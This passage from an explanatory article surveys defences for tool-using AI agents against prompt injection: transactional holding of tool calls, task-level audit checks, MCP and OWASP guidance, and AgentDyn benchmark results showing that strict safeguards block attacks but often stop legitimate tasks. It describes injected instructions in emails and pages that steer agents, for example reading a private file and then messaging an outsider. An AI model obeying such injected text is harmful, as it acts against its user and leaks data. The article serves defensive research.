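In a test with emails, Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. In another test, on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, each call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving unwanted effects, while most other recovery methods completed 0% to 7%. A method that restores an earlier saved state did about as well as Atomix, at 53%, but restoring the agent's state can't undo an email that has already been sent.

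Atomix depends on correct descriptions of each tool and doesn't check whether a call makes sense. It would hold the reply to the wrong Priya and then send it, unless the developer attached a check that runs before the release. *Cordon* (2026) includes such a check. It holds back outside effects, checks all the task's calls together, and keeps records for a later audit. This can reveal a problem that no single call shows, such as when an agent reads a private file early in a task and messages an outsider at the end.

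Delaying a call is a problem when speed matters. If the office assistant held every `create_incident` call until it had finished answering emails, the engineer would learn of an outage late, so that tool should probably run immediately.

### What official guidance recommends

The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that host programs show users the arguments before sending them to a server. It leaves the rules for particular tools to developers. Wang points out that the July 2026 revision added a standard way to follow and cancel long-running tasks, but that MCP generally doesn't determine whether an agent may safely repeat a call or what proves that the call worked.

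Nikolaou and colleagues note that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the most significant risk for agentic applications. In its December 2025 list for these applications, OWASP recommends "least agency", which extends least privilege to how much an agent may do on its own. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, advises developers to reduce the damage that a successful attack can do. They could do this with any of the systems above, or with much cruder limits.

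### The cost in usefulness

Critics object that strict checks look good only because the usual benchmarks contain predictable tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has read something. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each also contains an outside instruction that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying. They combined these tasks with attacks to make 560 cases. The results for GPT-4o were:

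| Safeguard | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. It commits to a program before reading anything, so it can't respond to an unexpected login page. The tool filter failed for a similar reason, because it removed tools that seemed unnecessary at the start. DRIFT also begins with a plan but can approve departures from it, and it kept more than half of the unprotected agent's utility. Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model, completed 55.0% of the tasks, but about 9% of attacks on it succeeded.

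These figures overstate the loss for many uses. The researchers built every task around a surprise, whereas a request like the one about the printer follows a predictable course. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, although several of these safeguards rely on it to allow exceptions.

Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison because benchmarks let an unprotected agent take every action freely, while coding assistants and similar products ask for approval before many of those actions. If each agent has to work without approvals, the unprotected one completes far fewer tasks, and the systems with labels complete more than it does. Stronger models also lose less performance to these safeguards, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found with CaMeL, although a better planner still can't account for an instruction it hasn't read.

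The hardest requests to handle are those where the outside text is the task, such as "Please do what Priya's email asks". Ignoring all instructions in emails would make the assistant useless here, but trusting Priya's emails would let anyone who takes over the account give the assistant orders. The user has authorised something without knowing exactly what, so the host program has to show the user what the email asks for before acting.
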